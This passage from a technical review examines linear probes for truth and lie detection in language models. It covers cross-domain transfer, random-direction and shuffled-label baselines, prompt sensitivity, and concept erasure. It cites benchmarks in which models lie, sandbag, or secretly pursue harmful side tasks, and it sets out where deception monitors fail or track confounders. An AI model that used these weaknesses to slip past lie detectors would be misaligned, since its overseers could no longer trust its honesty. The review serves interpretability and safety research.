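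However, all seven domains were in the training pool, and neither the main text nor the appendices report a test with one domain left out. Ying and colleagues are right that finding general directions by "training and testing on all domains jointly" is straightforward, but success on the pooled data does not show that the model has a shared direction, for the geometric reasons given earlier.

They also tested the probes on three existing benchmarks, in which models lie about insider trading, deliberately underperform on tests, or lie while playing a role. Their list of training data suggests that the pooled probe was not trained on these benchmarks. If so, it did well on held-out data, but the test was easy, since most probes trained on a single type of fact also did well.

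In a separate experiment, which comes closer to the test that is needed, Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four types of truth other than ethics and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.59 for an 8-billion-parameter one. They conclude that reliable detection requires training on sycophancy. A shared direction may still exist, but they have not shown that a probe can find it without examples of sycophantic lies.

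Another reason to doubt that the pooled probe found a direction for truth is that "honest" has three meanings in the pool. In the factual domains, it means that the statement is true. In the sycophancy data, it means that the answer matches the model's earlier one. In the expectation-inverted data, it means that the statement is false, as the user expects. A direction for factual truth would rank the expectation-inverted statements in reverse. A direction for meeting the user's expectations might succeed on those statements, but it would probably be at chance on the sycophancy data, where the model always agrees with the user. The pooled probe does well on all of the data, so it cannot be measuring only one of these properties.

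The expectation-inverted domain effectively has swapped labels, so the pool includes a small version of the label-swap control. The pooled probe fits this domain along with the rest, as one would expect if it adds up separate directions, though one swapped domain out of seven is a weak test. The probe could instead be using a broader property that covers all three meanings of "honest", such as whether a response is appropriate in its context, but the scores of 0.55 are little evidence of one.

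### Why some probes transfer and others do not

Ying and colleagues can predict very accurately which probes will transfer. They use a cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary more:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A) × (w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A is the probe trained on one domain, w_B is the probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This quantity is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. A linear fit on it explains 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

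The two measures can differ widely. Suppose activations consist of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 1 and 0.01, and compare the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, which is almost opposite, while their weighted cosine is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25), or 0.6. The weighted cosine is higher because the second number hardly varies and so has little effect on either probe's score.

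The formula equals the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test statements. If a domain's own probe is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores must also separate true from false. Ying and colleagues leave the reason for the straight line to future work, but this relationship explains most of it. Suppose the domain's own probe gave every true statement one score and every false statement another, with equal numbers of each, and the other probe's scores were normally distributed within each group. Correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would then give AUROCs of 0.50, 0.61, 0.79 and 0.97, which lie close to a line.

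The R² of 0.98 is therefore much less informative about the model than it looks. The measure requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it cannot predict how well a detector will do on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled. It also cannot distinguish a shared truth direction from a common confounder, since either would make the scores correlate. It does give good reason to distrust ordinary cosines, including those of Azizian and colleagues, where similarity between probes explained only 35% of the variance in how much AUROC fell on another task.

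### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran a held-out test with a much smaller pool. They gave models correct and incorrect answers from several question-answering datasets and reduced the activations to the five directions that varied most closely with correctness. They then trained a linear probe either on TruthfulQA alone or on three datasets other than the test dataset.

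The next table gives the average AUROC over three test datasets: SciQ (science exam questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify). The probes in the last column were trained on the test dataset itself and use eight directions instead of five, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three other datasets | Trained on the test dataset |
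|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

On Qwen2-7B, a probe that had never seen the test dataset did almost as well as one trained on it. This is much stronger evidence that the datasets share something than a high score on pooled domains. The GPT-2 results show that pooling does not always produce transfer. These models contain some information about correctness in each dataset, but combining datasets hardly helped a probe on a new one. The reason is unclear because, as Cho and colleagues point out, the GPT-2 models are both smaller than the others and the only ones without instruction tuning.

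However, diversity may not have produced the gains. SciQ and CommonsenseQA are both multiple-choice question sets, so training on one could help a probe tested on the other. Separating the effect of similarity from that of diversity would require testing on SciQ a probe trained only on CommonsenseQA, but the single-dataset probes were all trained on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA may also be an especially bad choice of training set, because its wrong answers are popular beliefs.

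The averages exclude TruthfulQA as a test dataset, though it would have been the hardest. When the researchers asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was correct, its probability of saying yes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on the other three datasets, but 0.48 on TruthfulQA. A probe could therefore succeed on those three by tracking what the model would say if asked. Such a probe may well have found a shared marker of belief, but the test cannot distinguish it from a probe that tracks truth.

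Cho and colleagues also excluded a fifth dataset, HaluEval, on which probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47. The absolute cosine similarity between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions was only 0.08. Cho and colleagues say that correctness is present in HaluEval but "pointed elsewhere". A simpler explanation, and probably the right one, is that the HaluEval probes were detecting something about how the false answers were written. Even on the smallest GPT-2 model, a probe trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.98 on that dataset, whereas a probe trained on SciQ with the same model had only 0.58 on SciQ. A model that weak on science questions is unlikely to be that good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

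### One general deception probe or many matched ones

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues' *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) did not use pooled training, although its title suggests a direct answer to the question of a single direction. The researchers trained each probe on the same factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, to predict which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn about the instruction rather than whether the statement was true.

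They wrote 57 pairs of instructions. Sixteen targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or telling a white lie, and most of the others varied the wording of a general instruction. They trained a probe on each pair and tested it on ten datasets of responses that Gemma 2 9B had generated itself. The average AUROCs were:

- 0.689 for the baseline, a probe trained with an instruction pair from earlier work;
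- 0.721 for the single probe that did best on a small validation sample, a gain of 0.032;
- 0.797 when they picked the best of the targeted probes separately for each dataset, a gain of 0.108.

The "universal" probe in this comparison is the best performer among probes that each used one instruction pair. It does not combine training data from several kinds of deception, so its small gain is little evidence of what pooled training could achieve. The larger gain is too optimistic because the researchers used each dataset's labels to choose its best probe. On a dataset with only 54 responses, for example, one of sixteen probes may score highest by luck.

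Natarajan and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all the probes on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. Second, they generated new data for each of the sixteen kinds of deception. The probe for the matching kind ranked among the top three for eight of the sixteen kinds, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the baseline for twelve. So matching a probe to the kind of deception helps, but only some of the time.

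Other results point to a substantial common component. The scores of six of the sixteen targeted probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. This is what one would expect if these probes detect an instruction to deceive rather than falsehood.

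When they instead trained a probe on part of a test dataset and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. Each of these datasets therefore contains a signal that a linear probe can detect. Training on nine of the datasets and testing on the tenth would have shown how much of that signal the datasets share.

### Reconciling the results

The studies disagree less once one separates results on held-out domains from results on the training pool.

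| Study | Training data | Test domain in the pool? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets from 14 tasks | No, apart from possible shared questions | 69–70% accuracy |
| Azizian and colleagues | Six tasks | No | Above chance on average, but far below the task's own probe |
| Azizian and colleagues | All seven tasks | Yes | Slightly below the task's own probe |
| Ying and colleagues | Seven domains of facts and lies | Yes | High AUROC on every domain |
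| Cho and colleagues | Three datasets | No | AUROC of 0.73–0.91, but 0.50–0.56 for GPT-2 models |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Facts with one pair of instructions | No, though samples from three test datasets helped select the probe | AUROC of 0.72 |

The two groups disagree partly about what counts as success. Liu and colleagues compared held-out accuracy with that of a probe trained on a single dataset and called 70% a positive sign. Azizian and colleagues compared it with that of a probe trained on the task itself and called a large drop a failure. By that standard, Liu and colleagues' logistic regression probe also failed, since it scored 69% when the test dataset was left out of training and 79% when it was included. Both results are consistent with a modest shared direction alongside stronger domain-specific ones, but also with a modest confounder common to many datasets. The rise in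 accuracy with more datasets does not rule out a confounder, because broader training data might also help a classifier that does not detect truth.

The tasks also differ in where the wrong answers came from. Liu and colleagues supplied them, as did Cho and colleagues, and a capable model can often identify such answers as wrong. In the experiments of Azizian and colleagues, the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, and the model presumably represented many of them as true. A direction that tracked what the model represents as true would label those answers true. To predict such errors, a probe needs other signals, such as signs of uncertainty, and these may differ between recalling a name and doing arithmetic. The failure to transfer is therefore evidence mainly against a general detector of mistakes, and only weak evidence against a shared direction for what the model represents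 as true.

This explanation does not apply to sycophantic lies. The model had given a different answer without pressure, so a direction for belief should mark the new answer as false. The scores of 0.55 are therefore the most serious evidence against a shared direction that a probe can find from facts alone. However, the model switched answers more often when it was less sure of the original one. Ying and colleagues removed the cases in which its confidence was below 50%, but some of the remaining beliefs may still have been weak.

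In both Llama models, probes trained on facts were worse at detecting sycophantic lies after post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Their AUROC fell from 0.74 in both models to 0.62 in one and 0.59 in the other. Ying and colleagues found a similar change in two Qwen models, but only with a stronger penalty on large weights. This seems to conflict with Cho and colleagues' finding that only the instruction-tuned models showed strong transfer. But the two studies tested different things, and a model could represent ordinary facts more uniformly as it grows larger while post-training separates sycophancy from those facts.

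The held-out evidence is therefore fairly good for supplied answers to factual questions and poor for lies. None of these five studies trained a probe on facts pooled with several kinds of lie and then tested it on a kind of lie left out of training, though Ying and colleagues already have the data to do this.

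## Comparisons with baselines that contain no knowledge of truth

Researchers usually compare a probe's score on a held-out domain with chance. But a classifier that uses no information about truth from the model can also beat chance if the true and false test examples differ in some other way. Such a classifier's score is a fairer baseline than chance.

| Baseline | What it lacks | What follows if it matches the probe |
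|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on the words of the statements | The model's activations | Wording alone could account for the probe's score |
| A direction fitted to shuffled labels | Correct labels | The same fitting method gets a similar score from meaningless labels |
| A random direction | Any training | Many directions separate the test data, so the probe's direction may be nothing special |

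The last two are easy to confuse. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that shuffled labels test the fitting procedure, while a random direction that matches the spread of the activations tests whether any typical direction would work.

A probe such as (1, 1), which adds up separate directions, would beat all three baselines on its training domains because it uses what the model has computed about truth. Comparisons with the baselines therefore help test for a single direction only on domains the probe was not trained on.

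### How much the wording gives away

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a restricted description of the input, such as its wording, and the ceiling is the best score available from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

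A probe with an accuracy of 0.96 closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy if the baseline scores 0.50, but only 20% if the baseline scores 0.95.

The floor must be defined more loosely for truth, because the full text of a settled factual claim already determines its label. Garg therefore counts only what a classifier can learn from the words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters in the probe's own training statements. Garg sets the ceiling at 1, the highest possible accuracy.

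On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, this classifier was close to chance when trained and tested on the same kind of statement. The exceptions were the two sets of number comparisons, where it reached 97% and 99%, so we can learn almost nothing about the model from a probe trained and tested on either set. The next table compares the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, with that of the published difference-of-means probes on transfer between datasets.

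| Training data | Test data | Wording only | LLaMA-2-13B probe | LLaMA-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Plain and negated city facts | Negated Spanish translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Plain city facts | Negated city facts | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The first two rows favour the claim that the models have a truth direction. What the classifier learned from the wording of statements about numbers or cities was useless on translations, but the probes were nearly perfect on them. The probes must therefore have used something the model had computed from the statements.

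The headroom formula does not apply to the last two rows, because the true floor cannot be lower than the 50% that guessing gives. An estimate below 50% means that the cues in the training data predict the wrong labels in the test data. For cities, the classifier had memorised which city–country pairs were true, and the negated dataset repeats every pair with the opposite label. A simpler linear classifier that had not memorised the pairs scored 47%.

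The larger model's probe scored 37% on negated cities, close to the classifier's 35%, but it may not have memorised pairs as the classifier did. It may instead have tracked how closely a city and a country are associated, or how probable the text is. Word counts cannot measure either for pairs missing from the training data. A baseline classifier that scores at chance therefore rules out cues in the wording, but not a confounder that the language model computes. Adding each statement's probability under a small language model to the classifier's inputs would give a stricter baseline.

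Curated true and false statements are also unusually well matched in their wording. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar comparison for sycophantic responses. A classifier given only the text had AUROCs of 0.88 on factual questions and 0.84 on opinion questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.97 and 0.91 for Gemma-3-12B-IT. Probes on the activations did better by 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama and by 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma. The Gemma probes may still detect something deeper than wording, but their scores are very little evidence of it.

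### Why shuffled labels can beat chance

The most thorough test of shuffled labels concerns a different concept, whether a model detects that it is being evaluated. The usual probe is the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that explicitly mention an evaluation and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Researchers apply this direction to 400 other prompts, labelled "testing" or "deployment", and report the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over the model's layers. A score of 0.19 means that the AUROC was 0.69 or 0.31 at the layer with the largest value.

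Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, repeated this method with random labels. For each pair of training prompts, a coin toss decided which activation to subtract from the other. Noël ran 200 of these shuffles for each of four models in each of two prompt formats. On average, the shuffled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published score, depending on the model and format. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the shuffled averages were 0.220 and 0.203. No model beat its shuffled average by two standard deviations in both formats, though one did in the first format and two did in the second.

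The scoring partly explains why this seems to contradict the earlier point that a probe trained on coin-toss labels gets about half of new statements right. The score ignores the sign, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7, and lucky and unlucky directions do not average out to 0.5. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the score further.

In the test data, the "testing" prompts are multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests, so the two groups look quite different. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël does not treat this as evidence that the classifier is better than the probes, because it was trained on labels from the test set and the probes were not.

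When two groups of activations are far apart, even an arbitrary direction will tend to separate them. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' averages and V the total variance within the groups, added up over all dimensions. A random direction then typically separates the groups by d′ standard deviations, where

d′² ≈ |δ|² / V and AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

In the earlier worked example with s = 3 and no shared direction, the averages for true and false statements in a single domain are 6 apart. If the noise is spread evenly over 8,192 dimensions, a random direction has an AUROC of about 0.52 (or 0.48 if it points the other way). With only 100 noisy dimensions, the AUROC is 0.66. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, so a random direction can do much better than it would if the noise were spread evenly over the whole space. On Noël's data, the formula predicts 0.57 for a single layer,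 and the observed average was 0.60.

Other tests of random directions have been more favourable to the probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that random directions scored near 0.5 on average at every layer of six models, while its evaluation probes scored above 0.7 at the best layer. However, the range of the random directions' scores is more informative than their average, which tends towards 0.5 however well individual directions score, because a direction and its reverse always average exactly 0.5.

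*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) compares directions related to truth with random directions. The experiment fitted directions on questions about either maths or films and applied them to the other subject. In four models, the measured effects lay between 0.14 and 0.76, whereas 95% of the effects from random directions lay between −0.08 and 0.09. Random directions clearly cannot account for this transfer, but a confounder common to both subjects still could.

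### How far a direction depends on the prompt

Noël also tested whether different descriptions of the same concept give the same direction. Pairing six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of describing ordinary use gave 36 directions for each of ten models. The task that followed was identical in every version. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built from different pairs averaged only 0.37, an angle of about 68°.

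About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, 40% was specific to the wording that announced the evaluation, and 32% was specific to the wording that described ordinary use. The average similarity of 0.37 appears to include pairs of directions that share one of their two wordings. For pairs that share neither, these percentages imply a similarity of about 0.27.

The choice of wording could also reverse the conclusion about whether larger models score higher. Among four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 across the 36 pairs of wordings.

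Noël raises the obvious objection that this variation was manufactured by writing an unusually diverse set of prompts. Noël replies that two earlier studies, each using one wording chosen in good faith, reported correlations of opposite sign, and that both values fall inside the range of −0.99 to 0.94. This reply is weak because that range covers nearly all possible correlations, and because the two studies also used different models.

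A better defence is that the differences between wordings are repeatable. Noël split the test prompts in half and calculated the trends with model size separately on each half, and the two sets of 36 trends had a correlation of 0.78. This rules out noise in the test prompts, but it doesn't show how much the wordings researchers ordinarily choose would differ. Noël concedes that the size of the effect depends on the set of prompts.

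These results suggest only a risk for truth probes. Noël repeated the shuffled-label test on directions for refusing harmful requests, with similar results, but did not test truth directions. Researchers can also apply a truth probe to a bare statement, with no instruction whose wording could vary. The text-only classifier performed at chance on most curated true and false statements, whereas the two groups of evaluation prompts differ in almost every visible way.

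The risk is greater for lie detectors trained on the same statements under honest and deceptive instructions, because they are built in almost the same way as the evaluation probes. Natarajan and colleagues' probes were of this kind, and their scores also depended far more on the choice of instructions than on the choice of statements.

As with domains, low similarity between wordings does not rule out a shared direction, and averaging over many wordings should reveal what they have in common. Noël estimates what share of the variation in scores would reflect real differences between models under different experimental designs. With one pair of wordings, the share was about 2%. Unlimited test prompts would leave it there, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 54%.

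### Lies and honest denials in the same words

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) applied both wording and random-direction controls to lie detectors on Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that models produced themselves. In one of the benchmark's datasets, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question and is pressured to say it doesn't. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denied knowledge in 125 of its 139 lies there and in 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Checking only whether the reply denies knowledge, without using activations, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916.

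Their detectors were "persona directions". In the published version of this method, the model plays eight deceptive characters and seven honest ones, and the direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations. The method needs no labelled lies. At the middle layer, the direction's AUROC on the dataset was 0.593.

Al Zami and colleagues then added four characters who deny knowledge they have and six honest ones who either admit ignorance or give the answer. The AUROC rose to 0.912, but checking for denials did at least as well. The result was also within what they call the random band, the middle 95% of AUROCs from 1,000 random directions, which reached 0.926 on this dataset.

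A direction built from the ten new characters alone showed the problem, because it detected denials whether or not they were lies. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

To remove this cue, they kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." They also built a "knowledge direction", again without labelled lies. They wrote the same denials as the model's replies to 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. The table shows AUROCs at each model's middle layer. Only scores above the band's upper edge are better than random directions usually achieve.

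| Model | Lies, honest denials | Upper edge of random band | Published persona direction | Persona direction with added characters | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78, 112 | 0.733 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494, 729 | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435, 128 | 0.584 | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.602 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34, 85 | 0.622 | 0.484 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

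On Llama, an AUROC of 0.72 is no better than luck, although it would normally count as moderate success. The persona directions clearly beat the band only on Mistral, where the original version did better than the extended one. The knowledge direction beat the band on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. It did not beat the band on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies and the replies shared only their opening sentence.

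Even the knowledge direction's scores do not establish that it detects knowledge. The lies and the honest denials are answers to different questions, so a direction that separates hard questions from easy ones, or one topic from another, could also score well. A text classifier could tell the known questions from the unknowable ones 95% of the time. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.779, about the same as the knowledge direction.

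Over the whole benchmark, the persona directions did better. With the added characters, the direction's average AUROC was 0.18 higher on Llama, 0.09 higher on Mistral and 0.18 higher on Gemma than that of probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others, but 0.11 lower on Qwen. Qwen had often failed to stay in character, but the direction still scored lower than the probes after a new prompt fixed most of those failures.

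### Whether diversity itself helps

In the same experiments, Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on several datasets of lies together and tested them on a held-out dataset, which the studies in the previous section did not do. On Llama, probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.73 on the other five, while probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.85 on the sixth. Without the dataset of knowledge denials, the averages were 0.76 and 0.92. The lies therefore share something that a linear probe can find. But the pooled probes also had more training data, so this comparison alone does not show that the diversity of the lies caused the improvement.

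Their random characters are a closer control for diversity. Adding the ten purpose-written characters raised the persona direction's average over the benchmark's five datasets for Llama from 0.798 to 0.899, a gain of 0.101. To test whether arbitrary characters could help as much, they drew 35 unrelated characters from a public list, divided them at random into groups of eight and seven, and then added four and six more. The typical gain was about zero, but roughly one in six random additions gained at least 0.101, so the improvement from the purpose-written characters was not statistically significant.

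However, this test was impossible to pass. The gain had to exceed 0.253, the 97.5th percentile of the random gains, but even a perfect detector would have gained only 0.202 from the starting score of 0.798. Random directions start with much lower scores, so they have more room to improve. The failure shows that irrelevant additions can produce a gain of this size, but it is weak evidence that they produced this one.

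It is fairer to compare complete directions. The direction built from purpose-written characters scored 0.899, whereas 97.5% of directions built from random groups of the same size scored below 0.814. The characters' behavior clearly matters, even if the benefit of the last ten is unproven. Adding ten sycophantic and anti-sycophantic characters instead left the average almost unchanged, at 0.795.

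In another test, they varied the questions they asked the characters. The original 30 all asked for workplace advice. Adding 30 more of the same kind gave an average AUROC of 0.904, while adding 30 drawn from a varied set gave a median of 0.890 over 200 draws. Using all 150 questions gave 0.881, lower than the 0.911 from the best single group of ten. Most of the drop on the knowledge denials dataset came from questions that an honest character truthfully answers with "I don't know". Those answers put denials on the honest side of the contrast, which weakened the cue that had helped the direction on that dataset.

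*Telling FIBS* (2026) controls most directly for the amount of data. It trained 640 probes on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, varying the number of deception families in the training data from one to 28 while keeping the total number of examples the same within each comparison. It tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent secretly pursues a harmful side task. Adding families clearly helped in only 16 of 108 comparisons. The gains were largest with 6,000 examples, mainly compared with training on a single family, and almost disappeared at 15,000 or more. Using more examples helped every type of probe.

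Cooney found no overall gain either. Across 31 models, deception probes trained on one standard pair of instructions had a median balanced accuracy (the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.84. With Natarajan and colleagues' varied instructions instead, the median was 0.81.

These results are roughly the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found for factual tasks, where more tasks helped and more examples per dataset did not. This may be because the factual tasks differed more from each other than the families of deception did. Sentiment analysis and trivia questions have little in common, so pooling them can cancel out much that is specific to each. Families of deception written for one dataset may already share most of their direction, in which case adding more families would cancel out little.

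## Experiments that remove a direction or push along it

A probe that works on an unseen domain has found something the domains share, but the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) gave a clear example with BERT. A linear probe on BERT's activations was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet after they removed this information, BERT predicted words as well as before (94.0% accuracy before, 94.2% after). Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 90%.

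Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing its activations while it runs. They either erase the direction and check whether the model loses any abilities, or add a multiple of it (called steering) and see how the output changes.

### Two ways to erase a concept

To remove a direction w of length 1 from an activation x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (w·x) w

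Every activation then scores zero on w, but a new probe may still find the concept in what remains. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, therefore repeats the process:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train another probe on the changed activations, and continue until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label.

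Each direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, because the activations no longer vary along those. On word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP cut a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gendered words from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85%, so INLP removes only what linear probes can detect.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that two classes need only one round. They proved that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. For truth, it is therefore enough to remove the difference between the true and false averages. Their method, LEACE, does so while changing the activations as little as possible:

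1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Remove the direction that now separates the two averages.
3. Undo the rescaling.

With two classes, this amounts to

x′ = x − δ × q·(x − μ) / (q·δ), where q = Σ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE measures truth along q, the kind of direction a good classifier uses, but subtracts it along δ, the direction in which truth shifts the average activation.

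In Marks and Tegmark's example, a statement's length shifts both numbers in the activation equally, and truth shifts only the first. The probe's direction is (1, −1), while true and false statements of the same length differ by (2, 0). LEACE turns each activation (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂), which makes the activations of true and false statements of the same length identical but keeps the information about length. INLP would instead remove the probe's direction, and a second probe along (1, 1) would still rank a true statement above a false one in six of nine pairs. INLP therefore finds two perpendicular "truth directions" here, although truth moves the activation along a single direction.

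To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and still did not finish, while LEACE removed 17. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already found that removing the difference of means from word vectors did in one step what took INLP 10 to 15 steps.

### Five perpendicular directions

Ying and colleagues ran INLP with probes trained on all their domains together and obtained five mutually perpendicular directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on lies about insider trading, and the other four also did well in every domain. So "the truth direction" cannot mean the only direction that separates true from false. It could still mean the one vector along which the model represents truth in every domain, but INLP cannot show that such a vector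 exists or identify it.

Suppose the activations of the earlier model, which has separate markers for cities and arithmetic, also include a third number that is only small random noise. The probes (1, 1, √2) and (1, 1, −√2) are perpendicular, and both classify every statement correctly as long as the noise stays below about 0.7. With four noisy dimensions there is room for five such probes. A probe fitted to limited data will give some weight to noise, so removing its direction leaves part of the signal for the next probe to use. Five perpendicular directions can therefore come from a model with a single shared direction or from a model with none. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not ideal for erasing a concept, and say they chose it because it yields several accurate directions.

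Several perpendicular directions can also change a model's answers. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, optimised sets of up to five directions so that adding one made the model answer "Yes" to false statements and removing it made the model answer "No" to true ones. Random mixtures of the five flipped at least 97% of answers on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but only 27% on Gemma-2-2B. Because the optimisation rewarded a change of answer, it might have found directions that only favour the word "Yes", so these results are weak evidence that five directions represent truth.

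After removing the five general directions, Ying and colleagues removed others that smaller groups of domains shared (14 in all according to the main text, 21 or 22 according to the appendix). Probes trained on what remained still did well in their own domain, but most were near chance elsewhere. That failure to transfer follows from removing what the domains had in common. But nothing guaranteed that any signal would remain, so the success within each domain is a real finding. The remaining signal might be truth, or some quirk in how the researchers produced that domain's false statements.

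### Erasing one kind of truth

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth, such as definitional truth, and then retrained all the probes. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, but probes trained on the other types still classified their own type perfectly. If the model represented every type of truth only along a single vector, erasing one type would have erased them all, so this result rules out the strictest version of a single truth direction.

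Probes still transferred between some pairs of the remaining types, but not others. If all domains shared one direction equally strongly and each also had a direction of its own, transfer should have dropped by a similar amount for every pair. The uneven drops suggest that some directions are shared by a few domains but not all.

Ying and colleagues also estimate how much of the truth signal each possible group of domains shares. Their estimate gives the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than to one common to all. But they assume that erasing one domain destroys every direction it shares with others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two values. This direction mixes the shared part with the private one. In the earlier worked example with g = 1 and s = 3, erasing truth for one domain removes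 only a tenth of the shared part in the others. Transfer along a fully shared direction would survive the erasure, and the calculation would wrongly attribute it to a smaller group that excludes the erased domain. The estimate is therefore weak evidence against a direction common to all domains.

### Why removing the probe's direction proves little

Many studies run a simpler test, in which they remove the one direction a probe found and measure how much worse the model performs. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked whether removing the direction also removes the information, using small networks that track a running quantity, such as whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd. Jiang trained a new probe on the activations after the removal, and its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs.

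The reason is that a network can store the same information more than once. Suppose it stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy ruins the network's performance if later layers use it, and has no effect if they use the second copy. The second copy remains in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the network needs y.

Jiang then removed whole sets of directions with INLP. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the networks' above-chance accuracy. Removing up to 100 of the 128 dimensions eliminated between 78% and 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 4%. In two small pretrained models, removing 256 of 768 dimensions eliminated 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random sets, although probes could often still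 recover some of the information.

These results show that a near-zero effect from removing a probe's direction is no evidence that the model ignores the information. They are less conclusive about how much the networks need it, because the 100 directions chosen for their signal may also carry other information the task requires, and removing a random set controls only for the number of directions removed. They also don't show that removing one direction can never work. In the (y, y) example, the difference of means points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves no information about y. LEACE would have been a cleaner test.

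Even LEACE can leave truth information in the model when applied to pooled data. If the model has separate truth markers for cities and arithmetic, erasing the pooled direction (1, 1) moves true city statements to (½, −½) and true sums to (−½, ½). False statements end up at the same two points with the subjects swapped, so no linear probe works on the pool. Within each subject, however, a linear probe can still separate true from false perfectly. A model whose behavior didn't change after this erasure might still be using its separate markers.

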